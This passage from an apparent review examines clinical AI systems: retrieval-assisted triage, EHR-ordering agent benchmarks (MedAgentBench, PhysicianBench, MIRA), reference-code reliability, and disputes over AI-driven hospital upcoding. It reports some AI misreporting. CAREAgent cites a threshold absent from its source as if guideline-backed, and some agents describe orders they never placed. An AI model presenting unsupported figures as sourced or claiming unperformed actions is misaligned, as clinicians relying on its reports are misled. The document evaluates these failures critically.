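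Advice therefore helped, but three quarters of the answers were still wrong. The menu may explain part of this, because someone who knows that the patient needs a chest CT still has to pick the right entry from many that differ only in the use of contrast dye or the exact area, all within a minute. As in real ordering, participants had to both decide on a scan and find it in a catalogue, so the scores can't separate errors in one step from errors in the other.

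### A choice among five categories

In emergency triage, nurses in Hong Kong's public hospitals assign each arriving patient to one of five categories, from critical (seen at once) to nonurgent (seen within three hours). All five definitions fit in a model's prompt, so retrieval can help only by adding information about how to choose between them, not by narrowing the options.

Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, tested retrieval for emergency triage on 236 patients from one hospital. DeepSeek-V3 summarized the triage note and picked up to two relevant sections of the official triage guidelines. The software then filtered 3,000 past visits to the same department by age group and likely medical specialty, and found similar patients among those that remained. The model proposed one triage category based on the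 guidelines and another based on the similar patients, then reconciled the two. Senior triage nurses, who did not know the original category, set the reference answers.

Accuracy was 80.2% with retrieval and 54.2% without. Each source helped on its own, but past patients helped more than the guidelines. The guidelines were most useful for critical patients, whom explicit rules describe well, and past patients were most useful for the two middle categories, where the rules leave room for judgment. Some of the benefit from past patients probably comes from knowledge of local habits, as in Mount Sinai's emergency department study.

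Without retrieval, the model erred mainly by being too cautious. Wong and Wong group the five categories into immediate, urgent and nonurgent. By that grouping, the model without retrieval rated 68 of the 236 patients as more urgent than the nurses did and 4 as less urgent. With retrieval, those numbers fell to 30 and 3.

The model made four dangerous errors without retrieval and three with it, but the errors affected different groups of patients. The published precision and recall imply that, without retrieval, the model recognized all 46 immediate patients but sent four urgent patients to the nonurgent queue, where the wait is about four hours. With retrieval, it sent three immediate patients to the urgent queue, where the wait is about half an hour. Three patients are too few to establish a pattern, but retrieval made the model less cautious overall, and in an emergency department some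 of that caution protects the sickest patients.

The results are more favorable when judged by what happened to the patients afterward. Of the 130 patients who turned out to need admission or substantial treatment, the system with retrieval had placed 124 in the top three categories, the model alone 122, and the nurses who first saw them 117. No system put any of the 13 most severely ill patients in the two lowest categories. Retrieval helped most with the 96 patients with milder illness. The system with retrieval correctly placed 77 of them in the two lowest categories, compared with 66 for the model alone and 78 for the nurses.

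### Guidelines for treatment

Sarvari and colleagues built a management planner as a companion to their coding system. It uses retrieval for a much more open-ended task than coding. GPT-4.1 lists the possible diagnoses, and the software fetches the four closest passages for each from 9,559 articles in StatPearls, an online medical reference. GPT-4.1 then writes a plan covering tests, treatment and risks, with citations.

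Medically qualified members of the team invented 21 cases, and the software wrote three plans for each. Of the 63 plans, 62 passed all four checks, and the other failed because it cited its third reference before its second. Three of the checks covered the citations (whether they were correct, free of duplicates and properly formatted), and a language model judged the fourth, whether the plan suited the patient. The result is good evidence that the software cites real sources. It does not show whether those sources led to better treatment, because the study did not test GPT-4.1 without the articles, and the model might have written equally suitable plans from memory.

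### When retrieved guidance misleads

A search can return advice that is irrelevant, out of date or based on missing data, as the HEART calculator did. CAREAgent ignored that result, but a weaker model might have followed it.

More lookups are not necessarily better either. When Hou, Huai and colleagues grouped CAREAgent's ClinicalBench answers by the number of tool calls, F1 was 26.8 with none or one, 28.3 with two or three, and 8.9 with four to nine. They suggest that many calls add noise, but difficult patients may also prompt more calls, and the grouping does not separate these explanations. The figures also need some caution because all three are below the system's overall score of 31.9, so they probably come from a different run.

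The model can also depart from guidance the search found. In another of CAREAgent's examples, a patient taking interferon for hepatitis C had a low count of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, at 0.92 billion per liter. The search returned advice to reduce the dose at 0.75 or below. CAREAgent ordered the staff to withhold that week's injection and gave 1.0 as the safety threshold, a figure that was not in the search result. Withholding the drug may have been reasonable, and the hospital had done the same earlier in the treatment. But a doctor reading the order would think a guideline supported the 1.0 threshold. The imaging systems avoid this kind of error because software copies the recommendation from the criteria, and the model only chooses which entry applies.

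## Function-calling agents that place orders in health records

The systems in the previous section recommend orders that a doctor still has to enter. An agent with function calling can enter the order itself. Researchers test such agents in copies of a record system that hold de-identified patient records, so no order reaches a real pharmacy or laboratory. MedAgentBench, one of the first benchmarks for these agents, has 100 patient records from Stanford and 300 tasks written by two internal medicine physicians, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes it.

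### One potassium order, step by step

In one MedAgentBench task, a physician asks the agent to check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, to order replacement potassium and a repeat blood test for 8 a.m. the next day. The dose is 10 mEq (milliequivalents, the usual unit for potassium) for every 0.1 that the level falls below 3.5, so a patient at 3.2 should get 30 mEq. *MedAgentBench v2*, by Chen, Postelnik and colleagues (a different team from the one behind KREL), includes an agent's plan for this task.

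The agent first has to find the result. It calls a function that searches Observations, the FHIR record type for measurements, and fills in the patient's number and the LOINC code for potassium, 2823-3. The software turns the call into a GET request, which reads the data. The main danger is a wrong code. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent searched a patient's diagnoses for E27.4 and got nothing, although the record listed E27.40. It also got nothing when it searched for a thyroid test under LOINC code 3016-3. An empty reply can mean that nobody ran the test or that the record files it under another code, and the agent has no easy way to tell which.

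The server returns a list of results, each with a value, unit and time, and the agent has to pick the latest. Long replies fill the model's input. Chen and colleagues capped each reply at 200 items, while their grading software could read up to 5,000, so the agent may have failed some tasks because it never received the right entry.

A potassium level of 3.2 is 0.3 below the threshold, so the agent should order 3 × 10 = 30 mEq. When the level was normal, the agent sometimes still ordered the next morning's blood test because it took "also pair this order" as a separate instruction. Chen and colleagues concede that a person could read the sentence the same way.

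The agent then fills in two forms. The drug order is a MedicationRequest, with fields for the patient, drug, dose and frequency. The blood test is a ServiceRequest, with fields for the patient, the test's code and name, the priority and the reason. Software can check that the dose is a number, but that check would not catch a dose of 300 entered instead of 30.

Finally, the agent submits each form with a POST request, which creates a new entry in the record, and the server sends back a confirmation. Some agents describe the order in their written answer but never submit it, so the pharmacy has no order for the potassium mentioned in the note.

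Canceling an order is less obvious than creating one. Chen and colleagues' agent had to find duplicate orders for heparin, a blood thinner, and stop the older one. It failed to recognize that it could do this by submitting a request for the same drug with the status "canceled". In another task, it had to stop drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. It canceled one order for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, but missed a second that had no drug code and named ondansetron only in free text.

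### MedAgentBench supplies the codes

The best model in the original MedAgentBench study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues reached 91% with GPT-4.1 after redesigning the agent. The original agent had to write raw web requests, which often contained syntax errors. The new one had a separate function for each kind of request, a calculator, and a function to format the final answer. Its prompt also told it to write a plan and to check every condition before acting. Because the two results come from different models, and the functions and prompt changed together, the study does not show how much the new functions alone contributed.

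Adding a memory raised the score further, from 91% to 98%. Chen and colleagues took five failed tasks of each type, had a model write a short lesson from each failure, and added the lessons to the prompt. One task asked for a new HbA1c test (a measure of long-term blood sugar) if the last result was more than a year old, and the lesson was to order the test if the patient had no result at all. That is sensible, but the instruction did not cover that case, and the model that wrote the lesson could see the grading software's expected result. The original tasks also come from only ten templates. Some of the gain therefore comes from learning how this benchmark's wording is graded.

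The team then wrote 300 new tasks with a physician's help. One of the researchers, who had not seen the tasks beforehand, tested the agent on them without changing its design. The agent completed 266 (88.67%), which is better evidence that the design works on unfamiliar requests.

The text of these tasks supplies the codes to order. For a patient with kidney cancer, it gives C64.2 for the diagnosis, 74177 for the CT scan and CON417 for the referral. The original tasks appear to do the same. In the printed plan for the potassium task, the agent has the exact product code, 40032-917-01, before it searches for anything. The only possible answers for such an order are that one code or, if the patient doesn't need it, no code. MedAgentBench therefore tests whether an agent can read a record, apply a given rule and submit a valid form, but not the search through thousands of codes that makes coding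 hard.

### PhysicianBench's 100 consultations

PhysicianBench leaves more of the decision to the agent. Its tasks come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and replies with advice. Liu and colleagues started with 185 cases and kept 100 that required at least two steps of reasoning and more than one kind of data. The tasks cover 21 specialties and take 27 tool calls on average, compared with two or three for the new MedAgentBench tasks.

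The agent has 14 tools. Nine search the record for demographics, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, social history, drug orders, procedures, clinical notes, and existing requests for tests or referrals. Four create drug orders, requests for tests and referrals, appointments, and messages. The last writes a file, such as a management plan. None of the tools looks up codes or searches an order catalogue, so the agent has to take a test's code from the patient's record or from memory.

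Each task has several checkpoints, 670 in all, and Liu and colleagues grade them in three ways. For orders, a program searches the record after the run for a new entry with the right drug and frequency and a dose in the right range. An agent that only claims to have placed an order fails. For results such as a risk score, software computes the correct value from the record, and a language model extracts the agent's value from its text for comparison. For clinical reasoning and documentation, a language model grades the agent's work against a written rubric.

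A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, so completion scores are lower than the agents' pass rates on individual checkpoints. With 6.7 checkpoints per task, an agent that passed each one 89% of the time would complete about 46% of tasks (0.89^6.7) if failures were independent. The table shows seven of the 12 models.

| Model | Tasks completed in one try | Completed in all three tries | Tool calls per task |
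|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 35.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 5% | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 3% | 30.4 |

GPT-5.5 was also inconsistent. It succeeded in about 139 of its 300 runs, and 84 of those successes came from the 28 tasks that it completed every time. The other 55 came from at least 28 tasks, more than a quarter of the benchmark, that it completed in some runs but not in others, even though the request and the record were the same.

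Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 did better because it explored the record more thoroughly. In a direct comparison, Opus 4.6 sometimes contradicted the chart, for instance by saying a patient wasn't taking a stomach acid drug that the record listed. But the number of calls alone explains little, since Kimi K2.6 made as many as GPT-5.5 and completed far fewer tasks. Skill at coding doesn't carry over to these tasks either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second on Vals AI's coding test but second to last here.

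The benchmark's leaderboard lists the same 12 models, none newer than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Current models may well do better.

### A failed run and the pattern of errors

In the run with the empty searches, the agent, Claude Opus 4.6, found the right fact but ignored it. The patient was a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of the hormone cortisol, who had reported fatigue and unstable blood pressure. The agent had to judge whether her hydrocortisone dose was adequate and write a plan.

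The patient's diagnosis code, E27.40, did not specify the type of adrenal insufficiency. After many searches, the agent found a telephone note stating that she had the secondary type, caused by steroid eye drops and opioids. But it concluded that she had the primary type, in which the adrenal glands themselves fail, because she had a high level of renin, a hormone that helps regulate blood pressure. It recommended starting fludrocortisone, which patients with the secondary type don't need and which can raise blood pressure and lower potassium.

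The plan also included a referral to a cardiologist if her blood pressure stayed poorly controlled for four to six weeks. The checkpoint required a referral in the record, but the agent never created one. After 44 tool calls, it had passed two of six checkpoints.

On average across the 12 models, 50% of failed checkpoints tested clinical reasoning, 19% carrying out actions, 18% documentation and 12% retrieving data. Liu and colleagues conclude that clinical reasoning is the main bottleneck, but these shares depend on how many checkpoints of each kind the tasks contain. In the adrenal task, three of the six checkpoints test reasoning, and retrieval, action and documentation have one each. If other tasks have a similar mix, an agent that failed every kind of checkpoint at the same rate would produce almost the same shares.

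In the closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, most reasoning errors were omissions, such as a missing dose, monitoring plan or safety warning. Wrong conclusions like the one in the adrenal case were rare. Most failures to act were orders that the agent wrote in its note but never created. Software could catch many of these by comparing the note with the new entries in the record before the agent finishes. The omissions are harder to catch because that requires knowing what a complete plan contains.

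The standard comes from one specialist's advice on each case, and another specialist might have ordered something else. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks, but most practice internal medicine, while the questions had gone to specialists in fields such as hematology and urology. The reviewers were asked to confirm that each task reflected the specialist's answer, not to answer the question independently.

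### PhysAssistBench and requests that leave things out

MedAgentBench's instructions spell out each condition, which physicians seldom do when they talk to an assistant. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on vaguer requests in a benchmark named PhysAssistBench. Its 324 sessions, built from MIMIC-IV records, each contain four consecutive requests. The agent has 18 tools: nine that read the record, three that write to it, five that question a simulated patient, and one that the agent calls before answering.

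A language model grades each answer against a list of criteria, and a session passes only if each of its four answers meets at least 60% of its criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest session pass rate in English, 23.5%, which fell to 8.0% with a 75% threshold. It met the 60% threshold on 67.7% of individual requests. If the four requests were independent, that rate would give a session pass rate of 21% (0.677⁴), so the low session score is mostly due to the requirement that all four answers pass.

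The models averaged 82.6 out of 100 for looking up one fact and 76.1 for writing to the record, but only 54.9 for clinical reasoning and 47.5 for gathering data from several sources. Scores for writing to the record depended heavily on how the physician phrased the request. They were around 90 when the request referred to something earlier in the conversation, such as "the medication I just mentioned", but 55.6 when the physician left out the verb, because the agent could not tell whether to place an order or check one.

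Du and colleagues also gave eight of the models a fully explicit version of every request, with the same tools and patients. The original, vaguer wording lowered scores by 2 to 5 points on average, and phrases that refer to the whole case, such as "given all this", caused the largest loss. Requests that involved questioning the patient scored 26 points lower than those that involved only the record. The writing scores should be read with some caution because the grader judges the agent's answer, whereas PhysicianBench's program checks the record for the order.

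### MIRA in a simulated emergency department

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results in comparisons with physicians. Its agent, MIRA, runs on GPT-4o and handles an emergency visit from the first question to the decision to admit. A second language model plays the patient, answering only from the history that doctors recorded at the real visit. MIRA has 11 tools, which let it request an examination, order blood, urine and microbiology tests or scans, prescribe drugs, search for and schedule procedures, and admit the patient. Another tool passes the case to OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, which plans the next steps.

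By the paper's count, MIRA has more than 85,000 options, but it seldom chooses among that many at once. The blood test tool has 246 LOINC codes, the urine tool 28 and the microbiology tool 176. As the model writes, the software blocks any token that doesn't continue a valid option, so MIRA can't order a test that isn't on the list. More than 80,000 of the options are ICD-9 and ICD-10 procedures. For these, MIRA searches by description and chooses from a shortlist, as the language-model coding systems do.

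The 574 cases come from MIMIC-IV and cover eight conditions. MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of them correctly, with accuracy ranging from 72.4% for pneumonia to 98.6% for appendicitis. Ferber and colleagues gave 311 of the cases to two groups of physicians, who questioned the same simulated patient and had the same tools on a screen.

| | Correct diagnosis | Blood tests in the record that they also ordered | Requested a physical examination |
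|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 87.8% | 51.1% | 97.1% |
| Four board-certified physicians | 78.1% | 28.3% | 87.8% |
| Six physicians, four of them residents | 71.1% | 34.6% | 88.4% |

The gap in diagnosis is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for both groups), but the setting probably exaggerates it. The screen offered no panels, so a physician who wanted a complete blood count had to tick each measurement separately, which takes a model no extra effort. The physicians skipped the physical examination for about one patient in eight, although a doctor in a real emergency department would examine nearly every patient. They had less information partly because it took more effort to get, and this may have made their diagnoses less accurate. The physicians also worked in Germany, which has no separate specialty of emergency medicine, while the patients were American.

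The case selection also favored MIRA. Ferber and colleagues kept only patients whose emergency diagnosis matched the final one and whose records contained enough information to reach it. Every patient had one of the eight conditions, so the test doesn't show how MIRA would perform on patients whose stomach pain has a rarer cause or no cause that needs treatment. They also can't rule out that GPT-4o's training data included MIMIC-IV records, and they suggest treating the accuracy as a possible upper limit.

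Among patients whom both had diagnosed correctly, MIRA requested 53.5% of the treatment procedures in the records, compared with 38.3% for the board-certified physicians. It chose the exact code for all 124 keyhole appendix removals. A board-certified physician reviewed 468 of its prescriptions for 56 patients and judged the dose correct in 97.6% and the route in 97%. CAREAgent got 17% of doses right, but a dose had to match the recorded order to count as correct. MIRA's 468 prescriptions also included drugs that patients already took at home, which are easier because the agent only has to copy them.

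In a separate test with 80 constructed cases of pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung, a modified version of MIRA decided which patients to admit to the hospital. It admitted all 38 who needed it and 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. Unnecessary admissions take up beds but are much safer than sending home patients who need hospital care.

### What changes when the tools change

Every agent in these tests has tools, so the scores measure how well it uses them but not how much better it does than the same model without them. Comparing a model with and without tools is hardly possible for reading a record. Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025) found in *FHIR-AgentBench* that a patient's full record averages about 3 million tokens in FHIR format, and that putting the whole record into the prompt consistently failed.

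Their benchmark has 2,931 questions about single patients in MIMIC-IV, such as when a patient last had a phosphate test. It includes no orders, but it is the clearest test of how the choice of tools affects an agent. Lee and colleagues compared three tools:

- a query writer, with which the model composes its own FHIR request and can filter by code or date
- a retriever, which fetches all of a patient's entries of one type
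- a code interpreter, which runs Python programs that the model writes to sort, count or average the results

The tests covered several combinations of tools, with agents that had to fetch everything in one pass and agents that could read a reply and search again. The best combination, a retriever and a code interpreter with repeated searches, let OpenAI's o4-mini answer 50.0% of the questions correctly. Repeated searches helped because the agent found more of the entries it needed. Writing code helps with questions about an average or a first occurrence, where the answer may depend on dozens of entries.

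About 24% of the questions have an empty answer because the record contains nothing relevant. An agent has to distinguish these empty results from failed searches, because confusing the two in either direction leads to wrong answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Lee and colleagues limited each to 32,000 tokens of input. Newer models allowed more input would probably score higher.

None of these benchmarks compares the ordering agent with a model that has no tools, though such a comparison is possible. A physician could pick out the relevant parts of the record, and a model without tools could write the orders in plain words from those excerpts. If that model did much better than the agent on the same cases, the agent's main problem would be finding information. If both made the same omissions, better search functions would not help much.

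The effect of the number of functions is also untested. MIRA has 11, PhysicianBench 14 and PhysAssistBench 18, but the studies differ in so many other ways that comparing their scores can't show whether a longer list makes an agent choose worse. Du and colleagues offered all 18 tools for every request, including ones with no use in that session. Running the same sessions with only the relevant tools would measure how much the extra tools affect performance.

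## How far benchmark gains carry over to hospitals

Most scores for coding and ordering systems measure how closely a system matches the codes or orders people recorded, so they are only as reliable as those people. The reference codes in MIMIC-IV are one hospital's past billing codes. Even when they aren't coding for billing, professional coders who read the same documents disagree on many codes, and physicians often disagree about orders.

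### How often coders agree

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement by comparing the disagreement that researchers observe with the amount that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders decide which of 100 charts need an obesity code. Each assigns the code to 20 charts, and they disagree about 10. Two people who each picked 20 charts at random would disagree about roughly 32 (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32). Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.32 = 0.69, although the coders agreed on 90 charts. Most of that agreement was on charts that neither coded, which takes little skill.

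By this measure, Gan and colleagues found agreement of 0.67 for diagnoses and 0.41 for procedures between MDACE-2025 and the original codes. The coder who made MDACE-2025 reread 116 notes from the 61 hospital stays, considering each stay's notes together. The number of distinct diagnosis codes rose from 320 to 451, and the number of distinct procedure codes fell from 43 to 16. The coder also explained difficult choices in writing for seven of the stays.

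These changes reflect both the new rules and the judgment of the one coder who did the work. A second coder working under the 2025 rules would have helped show how much each contributed. The original MDACE coders raised their alpha from 0.53 to 0.97 by resolving their differences, so the higher figure shows agreement within that team, and another team might have settled on different answers.

Gan and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, which divides the codes that both coders assigned by all the codes that either assigned. Two coders who list ten codes each and share six have a similarity of 6 ÷ 14 = 0.43. The range in those studies was 0.31 to 0.53. Jaccard similarity (J) converts to the F1 that one coder would get if the other's codes were the reference:

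F1 = 2J ÷ (1 + J)

The human range of 0.31 to 0.53 is equivalent to an F1 of about 0.47 to 0.69. The best MDACE scores for RAG-Coding and PLM-ICD, 0.55 and 0.53, fall inside it, so an F1 of 0.55 is much closer to human performance than it looks on a scale that runs to 1. This doesn't make the systems as good as coders, because the records differ (one of the two studies used Russian ones) and a system and a coder with equal scores can make different mistakes. For example, a coder who picks a neighboring code loses as many points as a system that reports a symptom the diagnosis already explains.

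### Physicians coding 90 emergency diagnoses

Many emergency departments in Scotland record the discharge diagnosis as free text without a code. For *Mapping Free-Text Emergency Department Diagnoses to ICD-10 Codes* (2026), Hartka, Alexander and colleagues drew 90 of these diagnoses at random from 2018–2021 records. Three physicians independently assigned an ICD-10 code to each diagnosis, and a fourth settled the disagreements. The researchers then compared the final codes with each physician's choices and with the results of a similarity search. The search used a small embedding model to pick the code with the closest title, with no language model to choose among candidates.

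| Part of the code that had to match | Physicians | Similarity search |
|---|---|---|
| First character | 93–96% | 89% |
| First two characters | 91–92% | 86% |
| First three characters (the category) | 88–90% | 83% |
| Full code | 76–79% | 68% |

The physicians' scores probably overstate their accuracy. When all three chose the same code, that code became the reference, so they were automatically scored as correct. The search did not have this advantage, and neither would a fourth physician who coded the same list from scratch.

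Even so, the physicians missed more than a fifth of the full codes on a task with no chart to read and only one diagnosis at a time. Accuracy fell between the category and the full code by about 11 points for the physicians and 15 for the search, so both identified the disease more reliably than its details. The search got 7 to 10 fewer full codes right than the physicians, out of 90 diagnoses. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval around the search's 68% runs from about 58% to 78%, which reaches the physicians' range.

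### What disagreement does to a small gain

Suppose a reference gives the right code 78% of the time, about as often as the Scottish physicians matched theirs. System A is right for 80% of patients and system B for 85%. If neither matches a wrong reference code by accident, A scores 0.78 × 80 = 62.4% and B scores 0.78 × 85 = 66.3%, so a real gain of 5 points appears as a gain of 3.9. A perfect system would score 78%, and any system that scored higher would be reproducing some of the reference's mistakes.

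Random errors in the reference codes hide gains more often than they create them. Coders' habits are a bigger problem. If a hospital's coders use an "unspecified" code for 6% of diagnoses even though the note supports a precise one, a model trained on that hospital's archive can learn to do the same and gain up to 6 points when scored against those codes. A system that reads the code book and picks the precise code loses those points. Six points is more than many of the leads researchers report over rival systems, and readers can't tell from the score whether a lead comes from copying habits or from coding well.

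On the MDACE records, RAG-Coding's lead over PLM-ICD grew from 0.02 to 0.08 when the 2025 codes replaced the original reference codes. RAG-Coding's access to the 2025 rules probably explains some of the increase, but one coder's preferences may also explain part of it.

Researchers can reduce the problem by having several people code each record and checking whether the system differs from each of them more than they differ from one another. Blind judging, as in Mount Sinai's emergency department study, also helps.

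F1 also counts all codes equally, a weakness that better reference codes would not fix. For a stay with ten reference codes, a system that reports all ten but wrongly adds anemia from blood loss gets an F1 of 0.95. A system that reports nine, omitting only a drug allergy, also gets 0.95. The extra anemia code can raise the hospital's payment by thousands of dollars and expose the hospital to an accusation of fraud, while the missing allergy code would probably not affect the bill.

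### Past orders as a standard

A recorded order shows what a clinician did, which may not be what the patient needed. In Yao and colleagues' test on emergency admissions, the scans clinicians ordered matched the expert panel's choice only 39% of the time. If the researchers had used those orders as the reference, a system that always made the panel's choice would have scored about 39%.

Records also leave out the reasons for an order. A patient may refuse a scan, or a laboratory may repeat a test because the first sample clotted. Some orders are routine. If a ward orders a blood count for every patient every morning, a patient who stays five days has five on record, even if only two were needed. Measured against that record, an agent that copies the routine has a recall of 1.0, while an agent that orders only the two useful tests has a recall of 0.4.

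Expert ratings avoid some of this, but they bring back the disagreement between experts. Wong and Wong's triage study also looked at patients' later outcomes, which are harder to dispute. But outcomes reflect only the care that patients received, so a record can't show whether a patient who recovered on one drug would have recovered sooner on the one an agent proposed. To find out, a hospital would have to randomly assign patients or clinicians to use the agent.

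### Mount Sinai's pilot and the case for a trial

The lookup method closest to working use comes from Mount Sinai's emergency department study, which tested it on 500 past visits, so no physician worked with the tool. In September 2025, Mount Sinai announced that its researchers were integrating the method into the health record system for a pilot, which had no results yet. According to the announcement, the method was not yet approved for billing but could immediately be used to propose codes inside the record and flag errors before a bill goes out. The researchers hoped to add secondary diagnoses and procedures later.

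Unlike a test on old notes, a pilot can measure how often physicians accept a suggested code and whether they keep checking suggestions after the first hundred correct ones. Seeing a model's answer doesn't necessarily make people as accurate as the model. In Yao and colleagues' experiment with simulated patients, a model's advice raised the share of correct scan choices by about 8 percentage points.

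Coding research has an earlier example of a proper trial, a 2019 randomized controlled experiment by Fung, Xu and colleagues on using problems encoded in SNOMED CT to improve ICD-10-CM coding. A problem list is a physician's running record of a patient's conditions. If its entries are already SNOMED CT concepts, software can translate them into candidate ICD-10-CM codes without a language model. The experiment is also one of the two sources for the range of Jaccard similarities above.

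Random assignment matters because hospitals rarely introduce a tool evenly. They may give it to their most eager coders, start with the simplest charts, or switch it on shortly before the code set changes in October. Any of these could make the tool look better or worse than it is.

A trial of coding time need not be large. If coding an inpatient chart takes 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and the tool saves 5 minutes, about 250 charts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A large hospital discharges that many patients in a week or two. Accuracy takes more work to measure, because experts who don't know which charts were coded with the tool would need to recode them.

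A denied claim doesn't always mean that the code was wrong, which limits the use of denials as a trial outcome even though hospitals already count them. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses some insurers of using automated rules to cut payments without reading the medical record, and adds that insurers often reverse these cuts on appeal. A trial that counted only insurers' first decisions would measure the effects of these rules as well as coding accuracy.

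### Blue Cross's $942 million estimate

The largest body of evidence from working hospitals comes from insurers. On September 24, 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of 31 health insurers, reported in a study that AI coding tools had helped raise its member insurers' costs. As Niasse reported in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (2026), the study estimated that more complex billing added $942 million in costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. About $653 million of that came from secondary diagnoses. The insurers cover more than 100 million people, so the added cost is under $5 per person per year.

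Insurers assign each hospital stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG) with a set payment. Many groups have tiers, and a secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication can move the stay into a better-paid tier. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, codes for partial intestinal blockage rose 55% between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, and codes for excess acid in the body rose 33%.

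An earlier brief from the same organization's data arm, on which the September study builds, explains the method more fully. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analyzed claims from April 2022 to March 2025, looking only at DRGs that have tiers. They compared what insurers paid in the last year with what they would have paid if the share of complex stays had remained at its starting level:

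added spending = number of stays × rise in the complex share × extra payment per complex stay

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 stays a year, the share coded as complex rises from 50% to 54%, and a complex stay pays $6,000 more. Spending rises by 1,000 × 0.04 × $6,000 = $240,000. The increase would be the same if 40 more patients had been seriously ill, so the calculation can't be used to distinguish better or more aggressive coding from sicker patients. Wennberg and colleagues looked at treatment to make that distinction.

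The study looks at anemia from blood loss after childbirth, which has one code (D62) and a treatment, blood transfusion, that is easy to find in claims. The table shows the share of maternity stays with the code and the share with a transfusion. The first row covers hospitals where anemia coding grew by about 30% or more.

| Hospitals | Anemia code, spring 2022 | Anemia code, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
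|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in anemia codes | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Little or no growth | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues read this as a change in coding with no matching change in care. Some of the rise may be a correction, though. The fast-growing hospitals began at about half the rate of the others, so nearly half of their increase (3.9 of 8.3 points) only brought them level, and the rest took them well past the others. Transfusions also rose by half there, although from a low base. These hospitals had one transfusion for every five anemia codes at the start and one for every ten at the end, compared with about one for every seven or eight elsewhere. That pattern is consistent with years of undercoding followed by some overcoding.

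An anemia code can be proper even if the patient did not receive a transfusion. Under the official guidelines, hospitals may report a secondary diagnosis that staff evaluated or monitored but did not treat. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* objects that the Blue Cross researchers misunderstand both the payment method and the federal rules on reporting additional diagnoses.

The most damaging finding comes from one Blue Cross company's audit of maternity cases at a hospital system where the share of maternity stays coded for anemia had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria for anemia. But the system was one of the most extreme in the country, the brief doesn't give the number of cases, and the insurer did the checking. Coders can also fail a clinical audit when they rely on the physician's diagnosis, as the rules require.

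Wennberg and colleagues also argue that the growth in stays coded as complex was concentrated in a few hospitals, which they take as a sign of changed practice. At the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of these stays rose 13 points, from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with 4.2 points at the others. But if all the hospitals were the same size, the other 90% would account for about three quarters of the total increase.

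### How much of the rise is due to AI

The claims and treatment data in the March brief do not show which hospitals used AI, so Wennberg and colleagues infer its role from timing, using press releases and surveys. In one fall 2024 survey with only 43 respondents, 45% of hospital respondents were testing or using autonomous coding. Comparing changes at hospitals that adopted a tool with changes over the same period at similar hospitals that had not would give much stronger evidence, and insurers already have the claims data to do this.

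The brief cites evidence that the trend predates the tools. One study found that US hospitals billed for more stays with major complications between 2012 and 2016 without a matching rise in severity, and federal inspectors found a similar trend in Medicare from 2014 to 2019. Those years overlap with the MIMIC-IV records, so a model that learns to reproduce billing codes from that period may also learn patterns shaped by billing incentives.

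BCBSA's own executives acknowledge that the rise may have other causes. *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of CNBC's reporting, quotes Luke Chalker, who leads the association's data science, as saying that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity." According to *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, told reporters that some of the rise may be correct coding but that upcoding (billing for more severe illness than the patient had) was more likely.

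The association has a financial interest, since its members pay these bills. In March, BCBSA estimated $2.3 billion in added spending nationwide, of which $663 million was for inpatients and at least $1.67 billion for outpatients. This estimate can't be added to the September figure because the two cover overlapping periods and different groups of patients.

Hospitals have an equally obvious interest in being paid more. The AHA's fact sheet, published the month before the September study, calls claims of upcoding by hospitals unsubstantiated and points to an aging population, more chronic disease and the move of simpler cases to outpatient care. The move to outpatient care could explain a gradual rise at most hospitals, because the remaining inpatients are sicker on average. Aging explains less here, because commercial insurance mostly covers people under 65, and it can't account for a threefold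 rise in anemia codes after childbirth.

AHA cites a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. The index is the average payment weight of a hospital's DRGs, so it rises when patients are sicker but also when coders report more complications, which is what the dispute is about. AHA's point that insurers also have upcoding problems is better supported. In 2025, a federal advisory commission linked upcoding to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans.

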